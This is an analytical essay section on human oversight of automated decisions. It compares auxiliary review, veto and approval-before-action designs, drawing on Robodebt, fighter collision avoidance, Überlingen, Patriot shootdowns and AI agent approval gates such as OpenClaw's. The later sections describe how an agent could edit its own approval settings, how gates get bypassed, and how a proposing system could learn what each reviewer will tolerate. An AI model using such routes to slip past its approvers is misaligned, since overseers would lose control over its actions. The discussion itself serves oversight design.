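Other data suggest that the remaining radiologist matters. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* retrospectively compared how two versions of a commercial system scored mammograms from women with cancer. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent with the older one. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers. A rule like MASAI's would have sent more than half of the interval-cancer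 mammograms to a single radiologist.

A second reader would probably have missed many of those cancers too. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening images from 119 interval cancers in Switzerland. The radiologists found no visible signs of cancer in 82 and classed the other 37, or 31 per cent, as potentially missed. A person therefore could not always have corrected a low AI score for an interval cancer.

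### Appeals against Robodebt

When a benefits agency lets software stop payments by itself, nobody checks the decision as the single radiologist does, so the claimant may have to discover the mistake. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015 and ended in June 2020, shows how badly this can work.

The scheme looked for people who had received too much in benefits. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that the scheme took a person's earnings over a longer period from tax records, averaged them across fortnights, and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. A student who earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, even though she had truthfully reported no income for the second half.

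If people did not explain the difference to the department's satisfaction, the department assumed it had overpaid them and demanded the money back, with a 10 per cent "recovery fee". It could take the debt from their current benefits or tax refunds. Staff had previously reviewed the most suspicious files by hand and often contacted employers. Under Robodebt, most cases went through without any human involvement.

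iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* notes that the software was a fixed set of rules. The software had no learned model of when it might be wrong, and its central assumption, that clients had stable fortnightly incomes, was usually false. Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, cites departmental data showing that fewer than one in ten did. Carney, an emeritus law professor, ruled against the scheme in 2017 as a member of the tribunal that heard appeals.

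According to Carney, the scheme raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people, but only one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, which implies about 400 cases. Kyrou, a judge, reports a somewhat higher number from the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal made 431 decisions that questioned the use of averaging and around 114 that accepted it, in total about one decision for every 1,460 debts. By either count, more than 99.9 per cent of the debts never received a decision from the tribunal.

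About 79 per cent of the decisions that Kyrou counts went against averaging. An official who looked only at the number of appeals, and not at their results, might have concluded that the system worked well and missed a serious problem.

Several obstacles kept people from appealing. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that the letters did not explain how or why a debt had arisen, and that many people who no longer received benefits did not know they had one. Carney adds that people had to complete an internal review before going to the tribunal. At one stage, the department deliberately left phone numbers and email addresses off its debt notices.

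Winning an appeal could cancel one person's debt without changing the rule that produced it. After Carney's ruling in March 2017, the department decided it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, but it kept using averaging and did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level. In 2018, the department was warned in an internal recommendation that challenging another ruling would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

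Going to court did not immediately solve the problem either. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Carney says that the government cancelled the debt at issue in the first Federal Court challenge just before the hearing, so the case ended without a ruling. The scheme ended more than three years after Carney's decision.

The volume of work may have caused some of the failure. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the 2017 ruling. She told the Royal Commission that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Even without everyone reading every decision, the department could have recorded how often it lost on the same point.

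Australia has since replaced the tribunal and required the new one to publish important rulings and report systemic problems. Kyrou thinks these requirements would have led the tribunal to address Robodebt by March 2017. Carney welcomes the changes but points out that the tribunal still learns of a systemic problem only if enough people appeal. Both could be right about Robodebt, since a few hundred appeals were enough to expose the error. A scheme that produced fewer appeals would be harder to catch.

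### Checks that do not wait for a complaint

Spot checks can find errors in cases that the software did not flag as uncertain and the claimant did not appeal, but they help few of the affected claimants. In the earlier example, 90 of the agency's 9,000 clear cases were wrong. A manager who checked 300 of the 9,000 at random would find three errors on average, leaving about 87 people without their money.

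A random spot check is more useful for measuring the error rate. If 1 per cent of files contain mistakes, a manager who checks 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the rate has risen to 5 per cent, she can expect to find about 15, which should prompt her to examine the rule that produced them. A targeted check might find more mistakes for the same effort, but it would not give her a reliable error rate for the whole caseload, and it depends on someone suspecting the right group.

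When the mistake is in a general rule, an auditor may do better to inspect the rule than the files. Carney describes such a mistake in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which suspends payments when job seekers do not meet their obligations. People had 28 days to reconnect with their employment service after the first notice of a failure, but the system counted from the failure. He cites an estimate that this put about 310,000 people at risk of losing their payments. An auditor could have found the error by comparing the software's start date with the law, without reading any claimant's file.

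Appeals were particularly unsuited to this system because a payment suspension did not count as a decision that people could take to the tribunal. In one quarter, the system suspended the payments of 194,670 people, about 30 per cent of those with obligations to meet. The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the framework and could not give an assurance that any part of it complied with the law.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. According to Carney, the government's later consultation paper left out regulatory oversight and enforcement.

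### Who chooses what the reviewer sees

The case for an auxiliary role is strongest when reviewers have little time and the software can identify difficult cases. Suppose caseworkers can examine only 1,000 of the 10,000 proposed stops in the earlier example. They will find 200 mistakes if they take the files the software marks as uncertain, compared with about 29 if they choose files at random. Caseworkers may also read more carefully than if they had to approve all 10,000, because that workload could lead to what Huang and Zhou call "approval fatigue", where people approve requests by reflex.

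The objection is that caseworkers do not control which cases they judge. The software sends them the files on which its confidence is low, and the claimants who appeal may be those with the most time, knowledge or help rather than the greatest need. A caseworker may notice the same mistake in several files, but she cannot tell how common it is unless she can also open the files the software handled alone.

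The agency also sets the limit for referrals, and it saves money when fewer files are referred. If referrals fall by half, the software may have improved or a manager may have raised the limit, and the caseworker's pile shrinks either way. It would be easier to tell which had happened if the caseworker could open any file and an outside auditor controlled the random sample. Neither change would ensure that a person considered each claimant's case before payments stopped.

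## The veto role: action unless someone objects

A reviewer with a veto can catch errors the software makes with confidence, because she does not depend on it to pick out the cases that need her, as a reviewer in an auxiliary role does. But if she does not object in time, the action goes ahead even if nobody has examined it. The main argument for taking that risk is that waiting for approval can also do harm, sometimes more than an occasional wrong action would.

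### What a veto needs to work

The benefits caseworker who has from Monday until noon on Friday to strike names off a list needs both notice and enough time to use her veto. The list must reach her and not a colleague on leave. At 15 minutes a file, she could check about 125 files in four and a half working days. If the list had 400 names, about 275 people could lose their payments without anyone checking their files.

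She also needs information, because a list of names and amounts would not tell her that one claimant's extra income was a one-off back payment. Finally, she needs the authority to stop the action, so her objection must bind both the software and her managers. Some of Poland's client advisers had this authority formally but not in practice.

When the window for objections closes, the software stops payments for everyone still on the list. If the reviewer lacked notice, time, information or authority, the result is the same as if she had consented. If she has each of these nine times in ten, independently of the others, she can stop a wrongful action only about two times in three.

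The agency could guard against missed notices by starting the objection period only when she opens the list. No payments could then be stopped until she had opened it, though she would not have to approve the stops. If she had flu all week and did not open the list, everyone's payments would continue.

### Vetoes and emergency stops

A veto comes before the action, so using it leaves the claimant's payments as they were, whereas an emergency stop interrupts an action that has already begun. If the caseworker halts the payment run halfway through, the agency has to work out who has been paid and who has not.

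Stopping an action midway can be worse than finishing it or never starting it, as when a driver brakes halfway through overtaking a lorry. A person with an emergency stop therefore has to judge both whether the action is wrong and whether it is safe to interrupt. An operator who can only stop an action after it has started has no veto in the sense used here.

### The argument from time and inaction

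The case for letting silence count as permission has four premises:

1. Some actions lose most of their value if they come late.
2. The reviewer cannot always answer in the time available.
3. When she does not answer, failing to act would do more harm on average than acting.
4. She can still stop the action when she sees that it is wrong.

If all four hold, the system should act unless she objects. The premise about harm is usually the hardest to establish, because urgency alone does not show that an action is right. Let *r* be the chance that the proposed action is right, *D* the harm of failing to take a right action, and *W* the harm of taking a wrong one. If the reviewer's silence reveals nothing about the case, the system should act when:

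rD > (1 − r)W

Suppose that 90 per cent of the agency's proposed stops are right, that a week's delay in a rightful stop costs £50, and that a wrongful stop does £1,000 of harm. Acting when the caseworker has not responded then saves an average of £45 per case but does an average of £100 of harm. The agency should therefore wait for the caseworker, even though the software is usually right. Acting without a response would become the better choice if a week's delay cost more than about £111.

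The premise that the reviewer can object in time can also conflict with the premise that she may be unable to answer. If she has no time to approve an urgent action, she may have no time to object to it either. The veto then protects people only when she happens to be quick enough.

### An aircraft that recovers by itself

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost their bearings or blacked out in a tight turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), fitted to F-16s and F-35s, is designed to prevent this. According to Shapiro's US Air Force article *Point of Recovery*, the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and prompts the pilot to avoid a likely crash. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, starts a climb at five times the force of gravity, and returns control.

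Shapiro describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G and fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor could only call on him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft up with less than four seconds to spare. If it had needed the student's approval, he would almost certainly have died.

The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, says the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli division gave that count at a conference, as reported in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026, in Russian). *Lockheed Martin’s Ethos for Seamless, Cross-Platform Autonomy in Future Battlespaces* (The Aviationist, 2026) gives the same company figures from July.

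Some of these pilots might have recovered without the system. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese pilot who blacked out in December 2025 and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet in an F-16V that lacked it. He woke after repeated calls from his wingman and pulled up himself. Even if a few of the 13 would have done the same, the system has probably saved several lives.

Warnings alone had not been enough. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 previously had six manual warning systems, none of which could help an unconscious pilot. They also annoyed pilots by warning too early, so some ignored them or switched them off.

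Auto GCAS could have had the same problem, because pilots can turn it off too. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains how its designers tried to avoid false alarms. Test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. This gave the engineers a "nuisance budget", the interval between the earliest automatic recovery that pilots would not find annoying and the latest one that could clear the ground.

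The system acts only in that interval, so it leaves the pilot free until almost no pilot would still be flying at the ground on purpose. The designers also ranked avoiding harm and interference above preventing a collision. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms did the most to earn the pilots' trust.

Automatic ground collision avoidance systems (Auto-GCAS) give the pilot a limited veto. Two chevrons on the pilot's display move towards each other as the danger grows, to warn the pilot. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* quotes an account of early tests in which pilots could override the automatic manoeuvre at any time. An override of 0.3 seconds in the wrong direction could lose hundreds of feet of height, which made a partial intervention more dangerous than either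 leaving the manoeuvre alone or cancelling it. The testers therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw controls during a recovery, but let the pilot pull up harder or switch the system off with a paddle on the control stick.

All four premises hold unusually well here. The reviewer may be unconscious, failing to act means a death, and a false alarm usually just spoils a manoeuvre. The system also has one narrow task, and its designers could test it thoroughly. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. Few administrative decisions come close to meeting these conditions.

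Auto GCAS can still go wrong. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust it too much may fly more aggressively. A Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, before the air force had fitted the system. A former instructor told NOWnews that people should not blame the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS. He said the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it could not have worked if that computer had failed.

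### Überlingen and the collision alert

On airliners, pilots have traditionally flown the equivalent manoeuvre themselves, in response to a TCAS resolution advisory. This case therefore tests what happens when an urgent manoeuvre has to wait for a human decision.

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet approached each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. TCAS advised the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. The Boeing's crew followed the advisory. Air traffic control had already told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they continued to do so. *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* records that the controller repeated the instruction and told them to hurry. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the first advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

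Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, concluded in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that a crew must follow an advisory immediately and then report the manoeuvre to the controller. Checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid the other aircraft. Both crews must also comply, because one aircraft's climb and the other's descent work only as a pair.

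Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, points out that US regulations at the time told pilots to follow TCAS over a conflicting instruction from a controller, while the international rules did not address such conflicts. He describes a near-collision over Japan 17 months earlier, between two aircraft carrying 677 people, in which a trainee controller had also contradicted an advisory. Under the present international rule, as OPSGROUP summarises it, pilots must follow an advisory unless doing so would put the aircraft in greater danger.

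The Überlingen collision supports the premise that there may be no time to consult, but it is weaker evidence that a veto would have prevented the crash. The Tupolev's crew did respond, and they followed the controller's instruction instead of the one from TCAS. If TCAS had started the climb automatically, they might have overridden it to keep descending. A veto helps when the reviewer is silent, but it doesn't settle whose instruction the reviewer should follow when two conflict.

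Pilots still often respond slowly or incorrectly to advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, examined radar data covering nine million flight hours for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. They classified only 38 per cent of advisories as followed. Compliance had improved markedly by 12 seconds after the advisory, but almost a third of advisories were still not flown correctly. Airbus cites a separate EUROCONTROL study from April 2021 in which crews reacted correctly in 58.7 per cent of cases.

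50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that the Airbus A380 and A350 can fly the advisory without any action by the pilot, partly because Airbus was concerned that pilots would react slowly or incorrectly. The pilot can take over, so her judgement now serves as a veto.

In a simulator study, *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that automatic advisories increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with a "crossing climb", in which an aircraft climbs through the other's altitude. Pilots may have used their veto and taken over because climbing towards the other aircraft looked dangerous, even though the manoeuvre was meant to keep them safe.

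### A hard stop on drug orders

The third case reverses the roles. In a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, clinicians proposed prescriptions and software blocked certain orders. The trial therefore does not directly measure how well a person can veto a machine, but it does test the claim that blocking an action can cause harm.

In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial, which they and their colleagues published in 2010. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is more likely to cause bleeding when a patient also takes a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist played an advisory role, phoning to warn about the combination. In the other group, the software blocked the order.

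The researchers called the block a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get round it by phoning the pharmacy or by stating in the alert window that they needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. After 57 per cent of the 194 alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, the figure was 13.5 per cent of the 148 orders that would have triggered an alert.

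The block was therefore far more effective than advice at changing what clinicians ordered. Clinicians often override softer alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which they overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

However, the block delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it preventively. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The hospital's ethics board ended the trial early, although it had at first questioned whether withholding the alert from the control group was ethical.

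Although the trial covered thousands of prescriptions, the alerts in the blocked group involved only 52 patients, so the four delays affected about one in 13 of them. The researchers found no clots or infections caused by the delays, and they did not establish how many bleeds the block had prevented. The trial shows that default-block can delay necessary care, but not that the block did more harm than good.

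A human veto might have reduced the delays. The hospital could have let urgent orders go ahead after an hour unless a pharmacist cancelled them. But if a phone call was missed, the patient would then have received the drug and faced the risk of bleeding. Whether that is better depends on whether the patient needs that antibiotic today or could take a different one.

### Watching for something to go wrong

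The case against the veto is that people are poor at watching a process and intervening at the right moment. In experiments in the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. A reviewer who rarely needs to object has a similarly dull job, which gets duller as the system improves.

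Engineers call it "management by consent" when automation needs a person's approval before it acts, and "management by exception" when it acts unless the person intervenes. In a 2002 experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 12 people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones, which they controlled manually, by consent and by exception. The automated advice was always correct for half of the participants and correct 95 per cent of the time for the others, who were not told this.

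Participants performed clearly better under management by consent than under either alternative. This suggests that having to approve each action kept them more involved, though the sample was small. The effects on workload and trust varied with the number of drones and the quality of the advice.

People can miss mistakes even when their approval is required. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the controller's instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation would carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict and allowed the proposed action, particularly when time was short. They did worst when the conflict was in how the automation would carry out the instruction.

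Olson and Sarter did not test management by exception, so their results cannot show which arrangement is better. They do show that either can fail when the pilot has too little time, because a pilot who cannot work out what the automation is about to do has no better grounds for approving the action than for not objecting to it.

In experiments where operators each supervised four simulated drones, management by exception produced the best performance on several measures, but operators using it showed signs of automation bias. An organisation that looked only at average performance might therefore choose this veto arrangement and overlook the errors that operators failed to catch.

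A veto lets one person supervise more machines, because she does not have to approve every step. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, which used simulations to estimate how many drones one operator could handle, suggests that planners can overestimate this benefit. Even for a highly automated system that acts unless the operator objects, the estimate fell by 36 per cent when it included the time operators lost when they no longer understood the situation. A plan for 11 drones per operator would shrink to seven.

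### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. The Patriot is a US air-defence system that can identify incoming threats and, in its automatic mode, fire at them unless the crew intervenes.

In March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado, killing both of its crew. The British inquiry found that the system had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they relied on that classification when they launched.

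In April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In his book *Army of None*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the battery to make its launchers ready, but did not order it to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. The crew could have prevented the launch only if they had realised that the system would now fire unless they objected.

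A task force of the US Defense Science Board later described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic and noted that crews had learned to trust its software. It also said that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq had launched nine ballistic missiles. If the system mistook one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, crews would see about ten false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so about half of the alarms would be wrong.

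When a missile really is coming, the case for acting unless someone objects is strong, because waiting could kill the crew and the people they protect. But *r*, the chance that the proposed action is right, has to be the chance that this particular alarm is real. A system that classifies nearly every aircraft correctly can still have a low *r* if real attacks are rare.

### What a proposer can get past a veto

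A reviewer with a veto can choose only between the proposal and no action, so whoever writes the proposals can exploit her dislike of doing nothing, even if she is fully informed and has time to review them carefully. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal described this problem in 1978 in a model of referendums on public spending.

Suppose the benefits agency wants to recover an overpayment through monthly deductions, and the caseworker thinks £20 a month is right. She can stop a deduction, which means the agency recovers nothing, but she cannot change the amount. If she thinks taking too much is as bad as taking too little, £0 and £40 are equally bad to her, since each is £20 away from her preferred figure. Software designed to recover as much as possible can therefore propose £39, and she will not stop it.

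More generally, if the reviewer's preferred amount is *v* and the result of no action is a smaller amount *q*, the proposer can obtain anything up to:

2v − q

If the caseworker thought £30 was right, the agency could recover almost £60. The more she wants the agency to recover, the further the proposer can exceed that amount. If doing nothing would already give a result close to the amount she prefers, the proposer would gain very little.

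The same result applies when the reviewer's approval is required, as long as she cannot amend the proposal. The two roles differ once responding takes effort. Suppose the caseworker has to write a justification for each objection, and would accept a deduction £5 further from her preferred amount to avoid writing it. Under a veto, she would let through deductions of up to £45, even though she considers £45 worse than no deduction. If her approval were required instead, and approving took the same effort, she would approve nothing above £35.

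The model assumes that the proposer knows what the reviewer wants and makes one final offer. If the agency had to return with a lower figure after every objection, the caseworker could hold out for something closer to £20. But a system trained to maximise the money recovered could learn from a record of past objections roughly how much each caseworker will tolerate, without anyone telling it their preferences.

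The agency could remove most of the proposer's advantage by letting the reviewer change a deduction, for example from £39 to £20. She would then have to work out a suitable deduction for each claimant, which takes longer than deciding whose name to strike out, and she would still have to finish by noon on Friday.

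## The precondition role: no action without a judgement

If the caseworker's approval is a precondition for stopping payments, the payments continue when she misses Friday's deadline. Liu's LERA paper argues for this arrangement in any system whose actions can have irreversible effects. Liu, an independent researcher, published it as a preprint in January 2026. It supports its claims by reasoning alone and reports no implementation, experiment or case study.

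### What LERA requires

Liu defines judgement as the qualitative determination of whether execution ought to occur, and argues that it governs a system only if it comes before execution and the system cannot bypass it. An emergency stop fails the first condition because the action has already begun, and an approval step that staff can skip on a busy day fails the second.

The design has a judgement layer, LERA-J, and a governance gate, LERA-G. LERA-J determines whether an action may go ahead. It can draw on algorithmic analysis, fixed rules and human judgement, but it cannot carry out any action. LERA-G blocks every route to execution until it receives a valid signal from LERA-J.

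Two axioms connect these parts. Under the first, execution requires "structural permission", whatever the system is capable of doing. In Liu's notation, execution E is defined only if the authorisation G(J) has been satisfied, where J is the judgement and G is the gate's response to it. The second axiom makes execution the "structural consequence" of judgement. The approval must be what enables the action, so it is not enough that someone happened to approve it earlier.

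Together, the axioms change the default from executing an action to blocking it. Liu acknowledges that this will slow some actions down, but accepts the delay for the sake of accountability in high-risk work.

### A stop order at the gate

Suppose the agency's software proposes to stop payments to the claimant who left hospital last week. The proposal goes to the judgement layer, which here consists of the income estimate, the agency's rules on illness and the caseworker. The caseworker reads the file and decides the agency should not stop the payments now. The layer sends no permission, so the gate stays shut and the agency pays the claimant as usual.

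If the caseworker approves the stop, the layer sends a signal. The gate checks where the signal came from, and the payment software then leaves the claimant out of the next run. If the caseworker is off sick, the layer sends no signal and the payments continue, even if the software's confidence rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent.

The layer's signal concerns only whether the action may proceed, so the caseworker cannot use it to amend a proposal.

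### Approvals that already block

Liu claims that approval workflows and emergency stops, like human-in-the-loop review, leave a system able to act by default. This is too sweeping for approvals. At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, the computer acts only if the human approves. Under the two-person rule for US nuclear missiles, one officer cannot launch alone. An industrial press with a safety interlock will not close while its guard is open, and Liu compares LERA-G to such an interlock.

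Liu also compares judgement to a circuit breaker, and LERA Institute's *FAQ*, on the project's later website, compares it to a fuse. Neither analogy fits default-block well, because a household breaker or fuse normally lets current flow until something goes wrong.

Much current software also blocks actions by default. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) propose controls for companies' AI agents in which a rule can allow an action, deny it or suspend it until a person approves. If no rule matches, the system denies the action. In an example in Anthropic's developer documentation, any answer other than "y" counts as a refusal. Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* explains that a request needing permission fails if the developer provides no way to answer it.

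Liu's stronger argument is that organisations may bypass approvals, downgrade them or record them afterwards when work is urgent or plentiful. Liu supports this only with Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's 2000 framework for choosing what to automate, which is not a study of approvals. Recent designs for AI agents provide better support. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), an agent pauses before sensitive operations until it receives explicit approval or, if configured, automatic approval. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates that test each proposed action against fixed rules. If a gate malfunctions, the action goes ahead, because the designers wanted to avoid blocking legitimate actions by mistake.

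An interlock also differs from a judgement because it checks a physical state, and nobody has to decide whether the press should run. The two-person rule does require people to act, however, so this kind of arrangement is not new. LERA's contribution is the requirement that designers use it wherever an action could be irreversible.

### When nobody answers

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can run commands on its user's computer. According to *exec approvals*, a page of its documentation from January 2026, when the agent was called Clawdbot, the system sends the operator a request if a command needs approval. The request shows the full command, the folder it would run in and the agent that proposed it.

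The operator has three choices. "Allow once" runs the command, "deny" blocks it, and "always allow" runs it and adds it to a list of permitted commands. If the operator doesn't decide before the timeout, the system denies the request, so the operator's judgement is a precondition for running the command.

A separate setting controls what happens when the system cannot reach any screen on which to show the request. The example in a later version of OpenClaw's *exec approvals* documentation sets this to "deny", which blocks the command by default. According to OpenClaw Playbook's *OpenClaw Exec Approvals*, a third-party guide, the owner can instead choose "full", which allows every command to run with no human present.

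Other designs handle a timeout differently. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security framework for agents, asks the user about ambiguous actions and blocks them if the user doesn't answer in time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests repeating the request, abandoning the action or proceeding with a "safe default". The last option works only if someone has decided beforehand which outcome is safe.

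A late approval can also be a problem because the circumstances may have changed since the action was proposed. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the details of a proposed action and lets the agent do other work while it waits. Once approval arrives, the system resumes from the saved point and carries out exactly the action the reviewer saw. If the software saves a stop order on Monday and the claimant sends in a payslip on Wednesday, the caseworker could approve the order on Thursday without knowing about the payslip. The agency could prevent this by checking the file again just before the stop takes effect.

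### What an approval guarantees

A gate can verify that a signal has the right form and source, but not that anyone thought about the case. If the caseworker leaves her screen unlocked, a colleague could approve forty stops in her name. The payment software would also accept her code from a script that entered it every morning. Liu requires a signal that only the judgement layer can generate, which should keep out forgeries from elsewhere but does not ensure that the layer exercises judgement.

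LERA Institute concedes that a reviewer can be rushed, misinformed or a "symbolic rubber stamp". It says LERA does more than add a person because LERA also requires clear responsibility, but it doesn't explain how a gate would distinguish a considered approval from a reflexive one. The gate is still useful because it stops any action that lacks approval, and a recorded approval can show whose authority the agency relied on.

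In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) divides an engineering project into small units of work and chooses how to use AI, if at all, in each. Software can accept or reject an AI-generated part if the part can be checked reliably against an agreed specification. In other cases a person must decide, perhaps because experts could reasonably disagree or because regulations require a named individual to do so.

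Tan calls this human-controlled work "Type C". Either a person produces the result with advice from AI, or the AI produces a draft that a person must accept before it is released. The project has to record who that person is, what authority she has, what she accepted or produced, her reasons and the evidence she consulted. It must also identify everything the AI contributed.

The resulting guarantee is "authorized human release", which means that no AI draft becomes the finished work until an authorised person accepts it. Tan makes no claim about how likely the work is to be correct, or whether the person would have done better without AI, because "human authority does not imply human correctness".

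For automatic checks, Tan can say more about accuracy. Let *A* be the share of cases in which the check accepts the AI's work, and *q* the error rate that the previous process would have had on those same cases. Of the work the check accepts, let *η* be the share that fails the specification, and *γ* the share that meets the specification but not the real requirement. If rejected cases go to a fallback that performs as well as the previous process, the increase in the share of correct results is at least:

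A(q − η − γ)

Suppose the check accepts 80 per cent of cases, the previous process would have got 6 per cent of those wrong, *η* is 1 per cent and *γ* is 2 per cent. The new process then raises the share of all cases with correct results by at least 2.4 percentage points. Tan provides no such formula for human approval. The framework sets no limit on a human approver's error rate, and someone who has seen the AI's draft may judge differently than she would have without it.

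Tan tested the framework on a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI-generated design program passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation had settled on a stable answer. Tan had set the required standard of evidence in advance, so those results went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing automatically. The case shows that the procedure can be carried out, but Tan does not claim that it made the structure safer or the work faster.

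### Whether a machine could give the judgement

Liu leaves open who or what should judge, calling this a "governance choice". But Liu also says that the system cannot fill the judgement position itself, that people and their institutions currently bear responsibility for irreversible consequences, and that LERA gives high-stakes operations a human anchor point. One way to reconcile these statements is to suppose that a separate machine could fill the position if society found a way to make it responsible.

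A machine could already meet Liu's two conditions. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that runs checks before an AI agent changes any data. Code compares the proposed action with earlier results, and a language model answers questions about whether the action complies with policy. The model also estimates the probability that the user requested the action or that an error message requires it. If the estimate is 5 per cent or less, the system flags the action as unrequested.

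These checks come before execution. Even if a designer made them impossible to bypass, the gate could receive a valid signal without anyone having judged the action.

The best reply is that a machine cannot be held accountable for the result, which is a reason to require a human judge even if she is less accurate than the machine. A claimant who wrongly loses her payments cannot make a language model appear before a tribunal or pay her compensation. The LERA Institute similarly says that AI may surpass people at many tasks without gaining the right to act. But LERA's architecture, as Liu defines it, does not require a human judge.

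### Who may change the gate

Liu says that nobody can bypass a structural precondition "without altering the system's architecture itself", so anyone who can alter the architecture can bypass the precondition. At the agency, those people might include the manager who sets the payment software's rules and the contractor who maintains the software.

An AI agent might also be able to change the settings that require human approval. OpenClaw keeps its approval settings in a file on the computer where the agent's commands run, so the settings are secure only if the agent cannot change that file without permission. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk in a system that helps scientists run large computations. By default, an agent can edit files in the user's project folders freely but must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because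 changes there could alter the agent's own permissions.

*OpenPort Protocol* (2026) requires that the credentials an agent uses to propose a high-risk change not be sufficient to approve it. This resembles a two-person rule, but it requires only separate credentials, and one employee could hold both sets.

People can also weaken a gate without changing its mechanism. Under the conflict rules that Raghav and colleagues describe, higher-priority policies take precedence, so an administrator could override an approval requirement by adding a higher-priority rule that allows the action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that if users always approve a type of action, designers should consider approving it automatically. Approvals given by reflex would then count as a reason to remove the human reviewer.

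The agency could also require approval for changes to the gate, but then someone must control that requirement. LERA Institute's *Architecture* lists a function for governing rule changes but describes no mechanism. The chain of approvals has to end with people whose authority comes from law or an institution and whom others can hold to account. In practice, "non-bypassable" can only mean that bypassing the gate would require the cooperation of particular people, so it matters who holds those positions.

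### When doing nothing cannot be undone

Liu wants to block actions because their consequences may be irreversible, but failing to act can be irreversible too. If a disabled man's benefit renewal needs human approval, he may lose his home if nobody reviews the case in time. Liu treats delay mainly as a loss of speed, which leaves out the harm done when a renewal never happens.

One defence of default-block is that people are usually more responsible for harm they do than for harm they fail to prevent. A wrongful action also adds a new harm, whereas staff can still step in when the software is blocked. This is a good reason for default-block when another person is available. But the default matters most when the reviewer has not responded, and then there may be nobody else to step in.

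The agency also cannot solve the problem by requiring a judgement for inaction. If it needed one judgement to renew the man's benefit and another to let it lapse, it could do neither on a day when nobody made a judgement. But his benefit will either continue or stop by the end of that day, so the agency, like every system, needs a default outcome for when nobody makes a judgement.

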